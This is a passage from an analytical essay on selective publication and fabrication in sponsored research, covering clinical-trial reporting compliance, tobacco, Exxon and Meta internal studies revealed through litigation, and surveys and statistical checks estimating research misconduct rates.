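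The FDA (2026) estimated in April that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. That is lower than the Oxford researchers' 2019 figure of 36 percent, but the two groups identified trials differently, so the method may explain part of the difference. Results for drugs that reached the market were also late on average. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

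The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but sponsors have had little reason to fear them. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, and they found no record that it had fined anyone. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. It has since gone further with a few sponsors, sending them noncompliance letters. The latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

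Oxford researchers also run a public tracker that names each sponsor with an overdue trial. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that a trial is overdue if it has no posted results a year and 30 days after the last patient's final visit for the primary outcome. The tracker allows for official extensions, but it does not accept a journal article as a substitute, because the law doesn't. The researchers were still updating it in July 2026. The tracker shows how many of the trials covered by the law were due to report results, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) notes that most of the 500,000 or more studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the requirements.

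### A high rate of missing trials can do less harm than a low one

Companies post results more often than universities do, but these figures don't clear them of blame. A rate of nonpublication doesn't show whether sponsors withheld trials because of their results, and only that kind of omission biases the published average.

Suppose a university and a company each run 1,000 trials of a treatment whose true effect is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.10 in each trial. As in the earlier example, about 516 trials succeed and 484 fail. The university publishes half of its trials, whatever the result, while the company publishes all its successes and half its failures. The company's published trials average 0.226, which is 13 percent too high, even though it leaves out only 242 trials. The university leaves out 500, but its published trials still average about 0.20.

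With half of the university's trials missing, the standard error of their average is about 1.4 times what it would have been. Readers can make up for this loss by waiting, because the standard error shrinks as the university reports more trials. More trials from the company would not correct the bias in its average.

Failing to report trials does harm even when it happens at random. The unreported Rennes studies cost about €5 million and enrolled 6,735 people, whose participation added nothing to the published evidence. Other researchers may also repeat a failed experiment because they never heard of the first one. Patients and taxpayers bear these losses, but random non-reporting doesn't bias the evidence towards a sponsor.

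The funding effect is a difference between sponsors, so withheld trials can cause it only if companies' decisions to publish depend on results more than other researchers' decisions do. If companies and universities hid failures equally often in similar trials, the published results of both would be exaggerated by about the same amount, and comparing them would reveal no funding effect.

### Whether the result decides

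Across medicine, trials with significant results in favour of the treatment are more likely to be published. In the Cochrane review, their odds of publication were 2.69 times those of other trials (95 percent confidence interval 2.02 to 3.60). Only 19 of the 204 reports contributed to this estimate, probably because a registry entry without results doesn't show how the trial turned out. To find out, researchers need the investigators' help or access to confidential files.

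An odds ratio of that size would arise if sponsors published 65 percent of successful trials and 41 percent of failed ones, which also matches the review's overall publication rate of 53 percent. In the example above, the published average would then be about 0.218, or 9 percent too high. Selection of this strength, acting alone, distorts results less than the record on antidepressants might suggest.

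The Cochrane estimate doesn't separate company trials from university trials. The best evidence on company trials alone comes from the FDA's files, where failed antidepressant trials were far more likely than successful ones to go unpublished. No equivalent files exist for university trials, so nobody can make the same comparison for a typical set of them.

DeVito and colleagues found in registry data that companies posted a large share of their results as the deadline approached, but that once a trial was overdue, a company's trial was more likely than a university's to stay unreported. One would expect this if universities were mostly late and companies had mostly decided not to report. It could also happen if the companies with overdue trials were small and had run out of money, and the timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

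*Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed randomised trials with posted results and found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to report a significant result, even after allowing for factors such as the trial's phase and whether the comparison treatment was inactive. This may be another sign that companies withhold failures, but they could also produce the pattern by running larger trials or dropping weak drugs early. Half of the trials gave neither an effect estimate nor a p-value for the first primary outcome, which further weakens the comparison.

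Companies publish the results of most trials they are required to run after approval. *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study in which 67 of 76 completed trials of this kind had published results. The rate was 94.4 percent for effectiveness trials and 75 percent for safety trials. Safety trials are more likely to produce results unfavorable to the company, so the gap is consistent with companies choosing what to publish based on results. But the sample is small, and these rates don't show whether the unpublished trials had unfavorable results.

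Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that "far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The agency's figure of 29.6 percent does not show whether he was right, because it covers every trial without posted results, including publicly funded ones, and the FDA did not say how many of them had failed.

According to Ross and colleagues, the 2007 act required results only for approved drugs and devices. A drug that fails its trials seldom wins approval, so its maker could lawfully keep those results off the registry. Studies of compliance exclude such trials because no report was due, so a company could have a compliance rate of 100 percent while the results for its failed drugs went unreported. Under the rules in force since 2017, sponsors of unapproved products can delay reporting, but only for a limited time.

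### The reasons investigators give

University researchers mostly give practical reasons for not reporting trial results. In the Rennes survey, 18 investigators (42 percent) cited lack of time, the most common explanation. The second most common was logistical difficulties, such as delays in obtaining the results.

Universities often have nobody whose job is to make sure trial results are reported. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) cites a 2018 survey of American academic organisations in which only 35 percent had a policy on reporting results. Monique Anderson, the lead author of the 2015 study, suggested that academics might not know the law or might lack the resources to comply. Goldacre and colleagues point to confusion over who is responsible. In Europe the university is the legal sponsor, but the work falls to the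 lead investigator or to office staff, who may since have changed jobs or retired.

These explanations are plausible, but investigators have reasons to give them even when they are untrue. Few would tell a colleague that they didn't publish a trial because it failed, and the record contradicted the Danish trialists who denied leaving out any outcomes.

Published evidence can also be biased when nobody set out to hide a trial. A researcher who has three finished trials and time to write up one will probably choose the one with the interesting result. The Cochrane figures are consistent with this, as trials with positive results took an average of two years to publish and the others took 2.6. A company that abandons a drug after a failed trial may reassign the team that would have written the article. In both cases, the missing trial would have been published if it had turned out better, so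 readers see a biased selection of results.

Investigators' answers about why a trial went unpublished are a poor guide to companies' decisions, because the lead doctor on a company's trial often doesn't control whether it is published. Companies seldom publicly explain why they left a trial unpublished, and the most direct evidence of their reasons is in their own files.

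## Internal company research revealed by lawsuits and archives

Company files sometimes contain both a withheld result and the memos in which managers decided what to do with it. These files can show what a sponsor knew and why it withheld the result, which comparing registries with journals cannot. The files on gabapentin and Study 329 each showed this for a single drug. Much larger collections have come from the tobacco, oil and social media industries.

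### How internal documents become public

Most of these documents surface through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant records. Documents obtained this way become public only if a judge unseals them or a settlement requires their release. Under a 1998 settlement with the state of Minnesota, six leading tobacco companies opened millions of pages to the public in depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England. A later agreement required most of the companies to put their documents online. Researchers still publish from this collection. The bibliography kept by the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation includes a July 2026 article on the industry's influence on breast cancer research.

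Employees and contractors have leaked some company documents. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown and Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied the papers. In a 1963 memo among them, Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel, wrote, "Nicotine is addictive. We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine". He was commenting on nicotine research the parent company had commissioned in Geneva. Executives decided not to give that research to the US Surgeon General's advisory committee, which was then writing the first official American report on smoking. The report, published in 1964, called smoking a habit, not an addiction. In April 1994, weeks before Glantz received the papers, the heads of the seven largest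 tobacco companies told Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

Journalists have also uncovered internal company research, sometimes in archives. In 2015, reporters found Exxon memos about global warming dating from the late 1970s onwards, some of them in a historical collection that the company had given to the University of Texas.

A leak can also lead to a lawsuit that reveals more documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal research to the Wall Street Journal, which reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. State attorneys general then investigated and sued (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

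### One laboratory's results at Philip Morris

The psychologist Victor DeNoble ran an animal laboratory for Philip Morris in Richmond, Virginia, from 1980 to 1984. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble*, his sworn evidence for the US government in its case against the tobacco companies, gives an unusually full account of which results a sponsor released.

The company wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. To screen candidates, DeNoble needed to tell whether a rat found a drug rewarding. Each rat had a tube in a vein and two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine through the tube and one that did nothing. The rats learned to press the nicotine lever and kept pressing it, more often when the doses were smaller. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage rats to press, which made it hard to know whether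 nicotine was the reward. DeNoble's team managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13.

The team also tested where in the body nicotine acted. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not work for nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects on the rest of the nervous system, kept working for it. The reward therefore came from the brain. DeNoble called nicotine a "weak reinforcer" in rats, which would work harder for cocaine. He said that rats' willingness to work for a drug was one sign that it was addictive, but not enough to prove addiction.

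Philip Morris approved a paper on this work in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review and planned to print it in September. In July, managers told DeNoble to withdraw the paper and cancel a presentation at a psychology conference. DeNoble recalled them saying that the work was sensitive and the timing wasn't right.

The testimony covers enough of the laboratory's experiments to compare the results with what the company did about them.

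| Experiment | Result | What Philip Morris did |
|---|---|---|
| General effect of injected nicotine | Rats became prostrate | Allowed an article (1981) |
| Where in the brain this effect arises | An area that controls balance | Refused permission to submit |
| Pressing a lever for nicotine | Rats worked for nicotine because of its effect on the brain | Approved a paper, then had it withdrawn |
| Repeated doses | Rats developed tolerance | Refused permission to submit |
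| Stopping nicotine after regular doses | No change in behaviour | Encouraged publication |
| Nicotine with acetaldehyde, another component of smoke | The two together were more rewarding than the sum of their separate effects | Kept confidential, at first under a code name |

The same few scientists did all this work with similar animals and methods, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the company's choices. The manager who recommended DeNoble for promotion in March 1983 described the finding that rats coped with the loss of nicotine as "most important for PM and the industry". Scientists then considered withdrawal symptoms a classic sign of drug dependence, so a study that found none was useful to a company arguing that nicotine was not addictive.

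Some of this secrecy was ordinary commercial confidentiality rather than selective publication. Executives discussed using the acetaldehyde result to design a cigarette for sale in South America, and any company might keep a finding with such commercial value from its competitors. DeNoble made the same distinction, saying that the lever-pressing paper was different because it "had nothing to do with the product".

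On 5 April 1984 the company closed the laboratory and had the rats killed. DeNoble testified that managers described the work as inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. The evidence for that reason is his recollection some 20 years later, but documents support other parts of the account. They include the laboratory's annual report for 1983, a 1985 note refusing permission to publish, and a 1986 letter in which a company lawyer warned DeNoble after he gave a conference talk on the tolerance results. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* quotes a draft report by Philip Morris's outside lawyers, who thought a study by DeNoble's team would "strengthen the adverse case of cigarette smoking as an addiction".

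In 1989, about six years after DeNoble's article should have appeared, scientists outside the company published strong evidence that rats will work to get nicotine. *Psychopharmacology* published an article on DeNoble's experiments in 2006.

### Research kept abroad

Philip Morris did its most sensitive work abroad. In 1970 it bought INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004), a statement for a society of anti-tobacco researchers, summarises what others had found in the company's files. An executive expected INBIFO to do "things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor and paid consultant, was the go-between, and few people at Philip Morris knew about the laboratory.

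INBIFO studied sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke non-smokers breathe. In a 1982 experiment, rats inhaled either sidestream smoke or mainstream smoke, which the smoker draws through the cigarette. The mainstream group recovered overnight, while the sidestream group still wheezed the next morning and had worse damage to the lining of the nose. INBIFO's scientists estimated that mainstream smoke would need to be about three times as concentrated to have effects as strong. In 1986, the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

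Between 1981 and 1989 INBIFO produced more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke, but its researchers don't appear to have published an article on the subject until 1994. Many of the reports may have been routine tests or parts of the same study, so these figures don't establish a nonpublication rate of nearly 100 percent. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for publishing nothing on a subject of such public interest. During the same period the laboratory did publish articles that questioned the standard test for a person's exposure to tobacco smoke.

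Later, INBIFO scientists worked on Project MIX, in which Philip Morris tested 333 cigarette additives. The company published the results in 2002 and reported that the additives did not make smoke more toxic. Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues (2011), in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives*, compared the articles with internal documents and found that the company's scientists had changed the analysis after early results suggested that additives did increase toxicity. The published articles divided the amount of each toxic chemical by the weight of particles in the smoke. If additives raise both the particles and a carcinogen by 20 percent, that ratio does not change, although each cigarette delivers 20 percent more of the carcinogen. When Wertz's team recalculated the figures per cigarette, 15 harmful chemicals had risen by at least 20 percent. The team also thought the animal experiments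 had used too few rats to detect an effect.

The published ratio shows whether additives make a given weight of smoke more poisonous. A smoker needs the figure per cigarette to judge whether they make a cigarette worse. Wertz's team could calculate that figure because the company had published accurate data.

### Findings of a federal court

In 1999 the US government sued the main tobacco companies under the civil provisions of the law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2006, after a trial of about nine months without a jury. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held most of the companies liable for racketeering and for conspiring to commit it, but excluded the smaller company Liggett.

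In a finding of fact reproduced in Blackstone Today (2009), Kessler concluded that over about 50 years, various defendants "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. Kessler found that they did so to maintain their public positions on smoking, protect themselves from lawsuits and avoid regulation. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

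Kessler ordered the companies to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. They also had to publish corrections. The last corrections were on signs at around 200,000 shops and had to stay up until June 2025, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

Judge Kessler's finding is the strongest evidence of intent in any of the cases, because she weighed the documents after both sides had argued over them, and an appeals court upheld her main conclusions. The finding refers to "different Defendants, at different times", so it does not mean that every company did all of these things.

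### Exxon published its science and advertised doubt

The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, was selective in a different way. Its scientists studied climate change from the late 1970s and published much of their work in journals.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, evaluated every warming projection they could find in the company's records from 1977 to 2003, including internal memos and articles by its scientists. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections matched the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in projections by academic and government scientists.

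They also gave the projections skill scores, which measure how much better a forecast does than assuming the temperature will not change. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than that assumption scores zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C in a decade and the forecast was 0.15°C, the error is a quarter of the error from assuming no change, so the skill is 75 percent. Exxon's projections averaged between 67 and 75 percent, at least as good as the independent ones. Its scientists had also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable.

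In an earlier study, published in 2017, Supran and Oreskes examined 187 documents to compare what the company told different audiences. About 83 percent of the peer-reviewed articles and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 percent of the company's editorial-style advertisements in the New York Times acknowledged this, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

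A comparison of Exxon's internal files with its journal articles, like the one researchers made for antidepressants, would have revealed few discrepancies. The bias came from advertisements that reached the public and differed from the articles, which specialists read. Exxon's research therefore offers little support for the idea that sponsored studies favour the sponsor, but it shows that a company can publish sound results and still mislead people who don't read them.

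ExxonMobil rejects this account. It dismissed the 2017 study as the work of activists and later published a critique in the same journal. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and the company objected that the study compared advertisements mainly from Mobil with research mainly from Exxon. The objection was fair, since one company's advertisements can't contradict what only another company knew. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 with additional documents. They reported that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research while running the advertisements, that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public, and that ExxonMobil continued to do so after the merger. In response to the 2023 study, the company said that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" reach the wrong conclusions.

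The University of Miami's record of the 2023 study lists among its funders the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had publicly condemned Exxon's conduct in 2016. Readers have reason to be wary of such funding, but they can check the result because the projections and the temperature record are both public.

### Meta's deactivation study

In the newest case, researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, an experiment on what happens when people stop using Facebook. American school districts that are suing Meta obtained documents about the project through discovery and described them in a court filing that became public in November 2025. According to the filing, as reported by Carrier Management (2025), people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less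 with others. Meta then stopped the project and did not publish the result.

Staff disagreed about what the result meant. Internally, the company said the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had influenced the participants. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact* quotes a researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping the findings quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

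Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Project Mercury was meant to overcome expectation effects. Participants in this kind of experiment know that they have left Facebook, so those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better simply because they expect to. Drug trials deal with this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo, but there is no equivalent for leaving Facebook. Stone said that the study began with a pilot to test whether its design solved the problem. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that it did not, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

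This is a reasonable scientific objection, and a week-long pilot is thin evidence, particularly about teenagers. But the objection does not explain why the company withheld the result, since it could have published the pilot with that caveat. For selective publication, it matters whether Meta would have stopped if people had felt worse without Facebook, because a pilot with that result would have had the same flaw. The available documents don't show this. They record only what the company did with the result it got.

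Meta's secrecy probably harmed science less than the withdrawal of DeNoble's paper did. A team led by the economist Hunt Allcott published an experiment in 2020 in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better wellbeing. Meta later cooperated with outside academics on a much larger experiment around the 2020 US election. The academics reported in 2025 that mood improved slightly among people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Meta therefore did not suppress all such evidence, and the later study may have come out because Meta had agreed to work with outside researchers before the result was known.

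Courts have dealt with several cases against Meta in 2026, but most concerned how the company designed its products. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March for harming a young user, a day after a verdict in New Mexico. In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. That month a second teenage plaintiff dropped a case days before trial.

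The trial most relevant to hidden research opened in Oakland, California, in August. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* describes it as a test of whether Meta had hidden or downplayed harm to minors. It ended within two weeks without a verdict, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Meta settled with another teenager during a trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The allegations about Project Mercury are therefore much less well established than the findings against the tobacco companies, which a judge reached after hearing the defence.

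### What documents chosen by litigants can prove

Lawyers search a company's files for documents that will help them win. If one company shelved 20 of its 1,000 internal studies because of their results and another shelved 500 of 1,000, lawyers could find ten striking examples at either, and the two complaints would look much alike. These documents can prove that a company withheld a particular result, but to measure how often it did so, researchers need a record of all its studies. Even DeNoble's testimony, which covers most of one laboratory's main experiments, leaves out the rest of Philip Morris's research.

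Academics who use the archives also have to choose which documents to rely on. For *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's documents, searches for phrases such as "nicotine addiction" returned more than 40,000 results. The researchers selected documents by relevance and novelty, read them repeatedly and arranged them in a timeline. This is normal practice for historians, but another team could pick different documents and give a somewhat different account. Many academics who do this work also campaign against the industry. Open archives reduce the problem because critics can search them for contrary evidence.

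Companies also influence which records become public, in their own favour. They can withhold correspondence with their lawyers as privileged. They can also destroy records, and Kessler found that tobacco companies had done so. A former Philip Morris scientist recalled hearing that some sensitive results were passed on by word of mouth. A company that expects a lawsuit may write less down, so a lack of records is weak evidence that it has nothing to hide.

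Stopping the research leaves even less to find. Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory and Meta ended Project Mercury after the pilot, so the larger studies that might have followed don't exist, and a search for unpublished results can't count them. Outsiders may never learn that a line of work began if nobody requires a list of studies, as with most of the tests that AI developers run on their own models.

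This evidence leaves out companies that have not been sued. Lawsuits target companies that are suspected of causing harm and can pay damages, and broad discovery is largely an American practice. Tobacco, oil and social media companies are therefore a poor sample of sponsors in general. Companies that have not been sued might publish all their research, or they might withhold just as much.

### Withheld data and invented data

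The measurements that companies withheld or obscured in these cases were mostly accurate. DeNoble's rats did work for nicotine, INBIFO recorded that sidestream smoke was more toxic, and Exxon's scientists forecast warming well. Even the Project MIX articles contained the figures that Wertz's team needed to challenge them.

Philip Morris wanted to know more about its products than its critics did, and invented data would not have helped. Companies use internal studies to make their own decisions, so managers need accurate results even if they don't want anyone else to see them.

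Rylander sued two anti-smoking campaigners for libel in Geneva after they exposed his work for Philip Morris, and he lost. According to Hedley, the court spoke of "unprecedented scientific fraud". Hedley also quotes the conclusion of a University of Geneva committee, which is mainly about concealment. The committee found that Rylander had accepted a secrecy clause that led him to suppress what he knew about the toxic effects of smoking, and it doubted the validity of his work on tobacco smoke. Rylander rejected the findings.

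The files contain many cases of withheld data and few of invented data, but they are weaker evidence that invention was rare than that withholding was common. A manager who wants to hold back a paper has to tell its author, usually in writing, and may have to consult lawyers. Someone who invents a patient's score needs nobody's permission and has no reason to mention it in a memo, so lawyers reading the correspondence would probably miss it. The miscoded events in Study 329 came to light only through doctors' original forms, and hardly any work on these archives has included such a check.

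## How common fabrication is compared with selective reporting

Researchers have had to look beyond company files to estimate how often scientists invent data. Some ask scientists anonymously whether they have done it. Others search trial data for patterns that real patients would be unlikely to produce, or use government inspectors' findings. Their estimates range from about 0.2 percent to 44 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

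### What scientists admit about themselves

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) reviewed 21 surveys carried out between about 1986 and 2005, most of them in the United States. In the seven that asked scientists about their own conduct, a pooled 1.97 percent admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45). Only 1.06 percent did so when the question used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", and scientists were more likely to admit that they had "modified" results than that they had reported results they knew to be untrue.

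In the same surveys, up to 33.7 percent of respondents admitted questionable research practices, which bias results without inventing them. One of these was changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder.

Someone who has falsified data has strong reasons not to admit it, even anonymously. Researchers tried to measure this reluctance in a survey of American university psychologists. They emailed 5,964 psychologists, and 2,155 responded to questions about ten practices. The researchers told some respondents that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, and would donate more if a scoring formula rated the answers as truthful. The formula compared what people said about themselves with what they predicted others would say.

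Without the incentive, 0.6 percent of respondents admitted falsifying data, and with it 1.7 percent did. For selectively reporting studies that "worked", the figures were 46 and 50 percent. The rise in admissions of falsification could be due to chance, but across the ten practices the incentive tended to have a larger effect on those that respondents found harder to defend. Ordinary surveys therefore probably understate fabrication proportionally more than selective reporting, which makes selective reporting look more common relative to fabrication than it is.

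The researchers also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues did each of these things and how many of those would admit it. They combined these guesses with the admissions to estimate rates of 9 percent for falsification and 67 percent for selective reporting of studies. In this one survey, selective reporting was 76 times as common as falsification based on the plain admissions, 29 times based on the admissions with an incentive, and seven times based on the combined estimate.

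Estimates of questionable practices are also unstable. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, asked Italian psychologists the same questions, and 88 percent admitted at least one of the ten practices. But a German survey with different wording put the share who left out some of a study's measurements below 10 percent, compared with about two-thirds of the Americans. One reason is that having done something once differs from doing it regularly. When the American researchers asked 133 people at a conference similar questions and let them say how often they had done each thing, 64 percent of the admissions were of something done once or twice. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 4,709 researchers in five countries and concluded that involvement in questionable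 practices is widespread but not systematic.

The highest rates of admitted misconduct come from the Netherlands. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, surveyed researchers at all Dutch universities and university medical centres, and 6,813 completed the survey. Over the previous three years, an estimated 4.3 percent had fabricated data, 4.2 percent had falsified data, and 8.3 percent had done at least one. The combined figure was 10.4 percent in the life and medical sciences.

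The team asked about misconduct with a randomised response technique, which lets people answer honestly without revealing what they have done. In a simple version, respondents toss a coin in private. Those who get heads tick "yes" regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 520 of 1,000 people tick "yes", about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The remaining 20 are about 4 percent of the 500 who answered truthfully.

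However, small errors can distort the method's estimate when the behaviour is rare. If ten of the 1,000 people misread the instructions and wrongly ticked "yes", the estimate would rise from 4 to 6 percent. Fanelli also describes a survey of economists in which the method did not produce more admissions.

*Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 0.2 and 0.3 percent of the 7,291 respondents to a 2018 national survey admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch rates for fabrication and for falsification are each at least 14 times as high. Norwegian researchers are unlikely to be that much more honest than Dutch ones, so the gap suggests how much the survey method and who chooses to respond can affect the result. Just under a quarter of the researchers approached took part in the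 Norwegian survey. About a fifth took part in the Dutch one, counting only the institutions where the team could calculate the rate.

### What they report about colleagues

Scientists report much more misconduct by others than by themselves. In 12 surveys that Fanelli pooled, 14.12 percent knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or altered data. On average, 28.5 percent knew of colleagues who had used questionable practices. In a later meta-analysis, which also counted plagiarism as misconduct, 15.5 percent had seen others commit misconduct and 39.7 percent had seen others use questionable practices. Only 2.9 percent reported committing misconduct themselves, and 12.5 percent reported using questionable practices.

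These answers don't measure how many scientists fabricate data, because several people can report the same case. If 2 percent of scientists had fabricated data and seven colleagues knew about each of them, about 14 percent of scientists would know of a case. One survey avoided most of this double counting by questioning only one researcher per department about the previous three years, and 5.2 percent had observed fabrication or falsification. This method misses cases, though, because one person doesn't know everything that happens in a department. People may also judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves. Fanelli cites a study in which 24 percent of the reported cases did not meet the US government's definition of misconduct.

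Fanelli found that someone had taken action in only about half of the cases that survey respondents described, which helps explain why official counts are so low. Counts of cases confirmed by the US government imply that between one scientist in 100,000 and one in 10,000 commits fraud, but those rates reflect how hard misconduct is to prove more than how often it occurs.

### Searching the data

Journals can look for false data without relying on anyone's honesty. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, a hospital consultant and one of the journal's editors, judged that 73 (14 percent) contained false data and called 43 (8 percent) "zombie" trials, meaning that the false data were bad enough to have justified retraction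 if the trial had already been published.

The results depended almost entirely on whether Carlisle had the spreadsheet with each patient's measurements.

| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patients' data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without them | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Fabrication is easier to detect in a spreadsheet than in a published table of averages, because a spreadsheet holds thousands of numbers in which a forger can make mistakes. Carlisle coloured the cells by value to expose repeated blocks, sorted the rows by age, height and weight, and looked at the last digits. One trial had runs of the same numbers in one treatment group, which Carlisle noticed only at the fourth revision. Its authors said that a medical student had made the data up. Carlisle rejected only a few trials without a spreadsheet, including one with 32 results that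 all had even numbers of patients.

The 44 percent is not a rate for trials in general. At first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal requested them routinely, but only from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts, including China, Egypt and Japan. Carlisle used "false" for calculation mistakes as well as invented data, and judged the trials alone, knowing where each came from. If the unchecked trials were more reliable than the checked ones, between 8 and 26 percent of all 526 trials were fatally flawed. Carlisle admits missing some false data, so even the upper figure is uncertain.

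Researchers can apply another of Carlisle's tests to published articles. It compares the groups in a randomised trial before treatment begins, when only chance should make them differ in characteristics such as age and weight. Groups that are far too similar or too different are a warning sign. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (2026) recounts that Carlisle used the method on one researcher's trials in 2012, and that the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers. The test has found less in other fields. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* (2023) reports no sign of widespread non-random allocation in trials of spinal treatments. This is only mildly reassuring, because 84 percent of the trials in which Carlisle found false data had unremarkable baseline figures.

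*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) reports that a team applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and concluded that 95 (25 percent) should be excluded. An international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45 percent of eligible trials on similar grounds. A trial can fail such a check even if nobody invented its data, so these figures are better read as the share of trials that reviewers could not trust than as the share that were fraudulent.

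Screening images is a narrower check. Fanelli cites an examination of 800 papers submitted to *The Journal of Cell Biology* that found improperly manipulated images in eight. Screening can detect copied or retouched pictures, but not a photograph of the wrong sample.

Paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell the authorship, complicate all these estimates. A few people at a mill can put many invented studies into journals, so the share of false papers could rise while the share of scientists who admit to fabrication stayed the same. Mills sell to researchers who need publications, and a company testing its own drug for a regulator has little use for a mill.

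### What inspectors find, and what readers learn of it

The FDA gave its most severe rating, reserved for serious violations, to about 2 percent of 644 clinical site inspections in the 2013 fiscal year. From 1977 to 1990, the agency judged about 2 percent of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct, according to Fanelli.

Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, tried to find out whether these findings reached the journals. The documents from 421 inspections with the worst rating mentioned roughly 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that Seife could identify only 101 of them. Seife could link a specific violation to 57 published trials. The FDA had cited researchers for falsification or submitting false information in 22 of these trials, and for problems in reporting side effects in 14.

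The 57 trials led to 78 articles, and only three mentioned what the inspectors had found. For 59 of them, the inspection had ended at least six months before the article appeared. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

In one of Seife's cases, the FDA gave its worst rating to eight of the 16 site inspections in a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Inspectors found falsification and the discarding of medical records, among other things, and the agency decided the whole trial was unreliable. The journal article on the trial mentions none of this.

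Falsification and selective reporting overlap in these cases. A doctor at one clinic may invent the data, but leaving the inspectors' findings out of the article is selective reporting. Seife acknowledges that some authors may have removed the tainted data without saying so, and some of the violations were too minor to need a mention. The figure of 22 trials out of 57 is not a rate of falsification, because Seife started from the worst inspections and could trace only those that the FDA had left legible.

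### Why the rates don't compare

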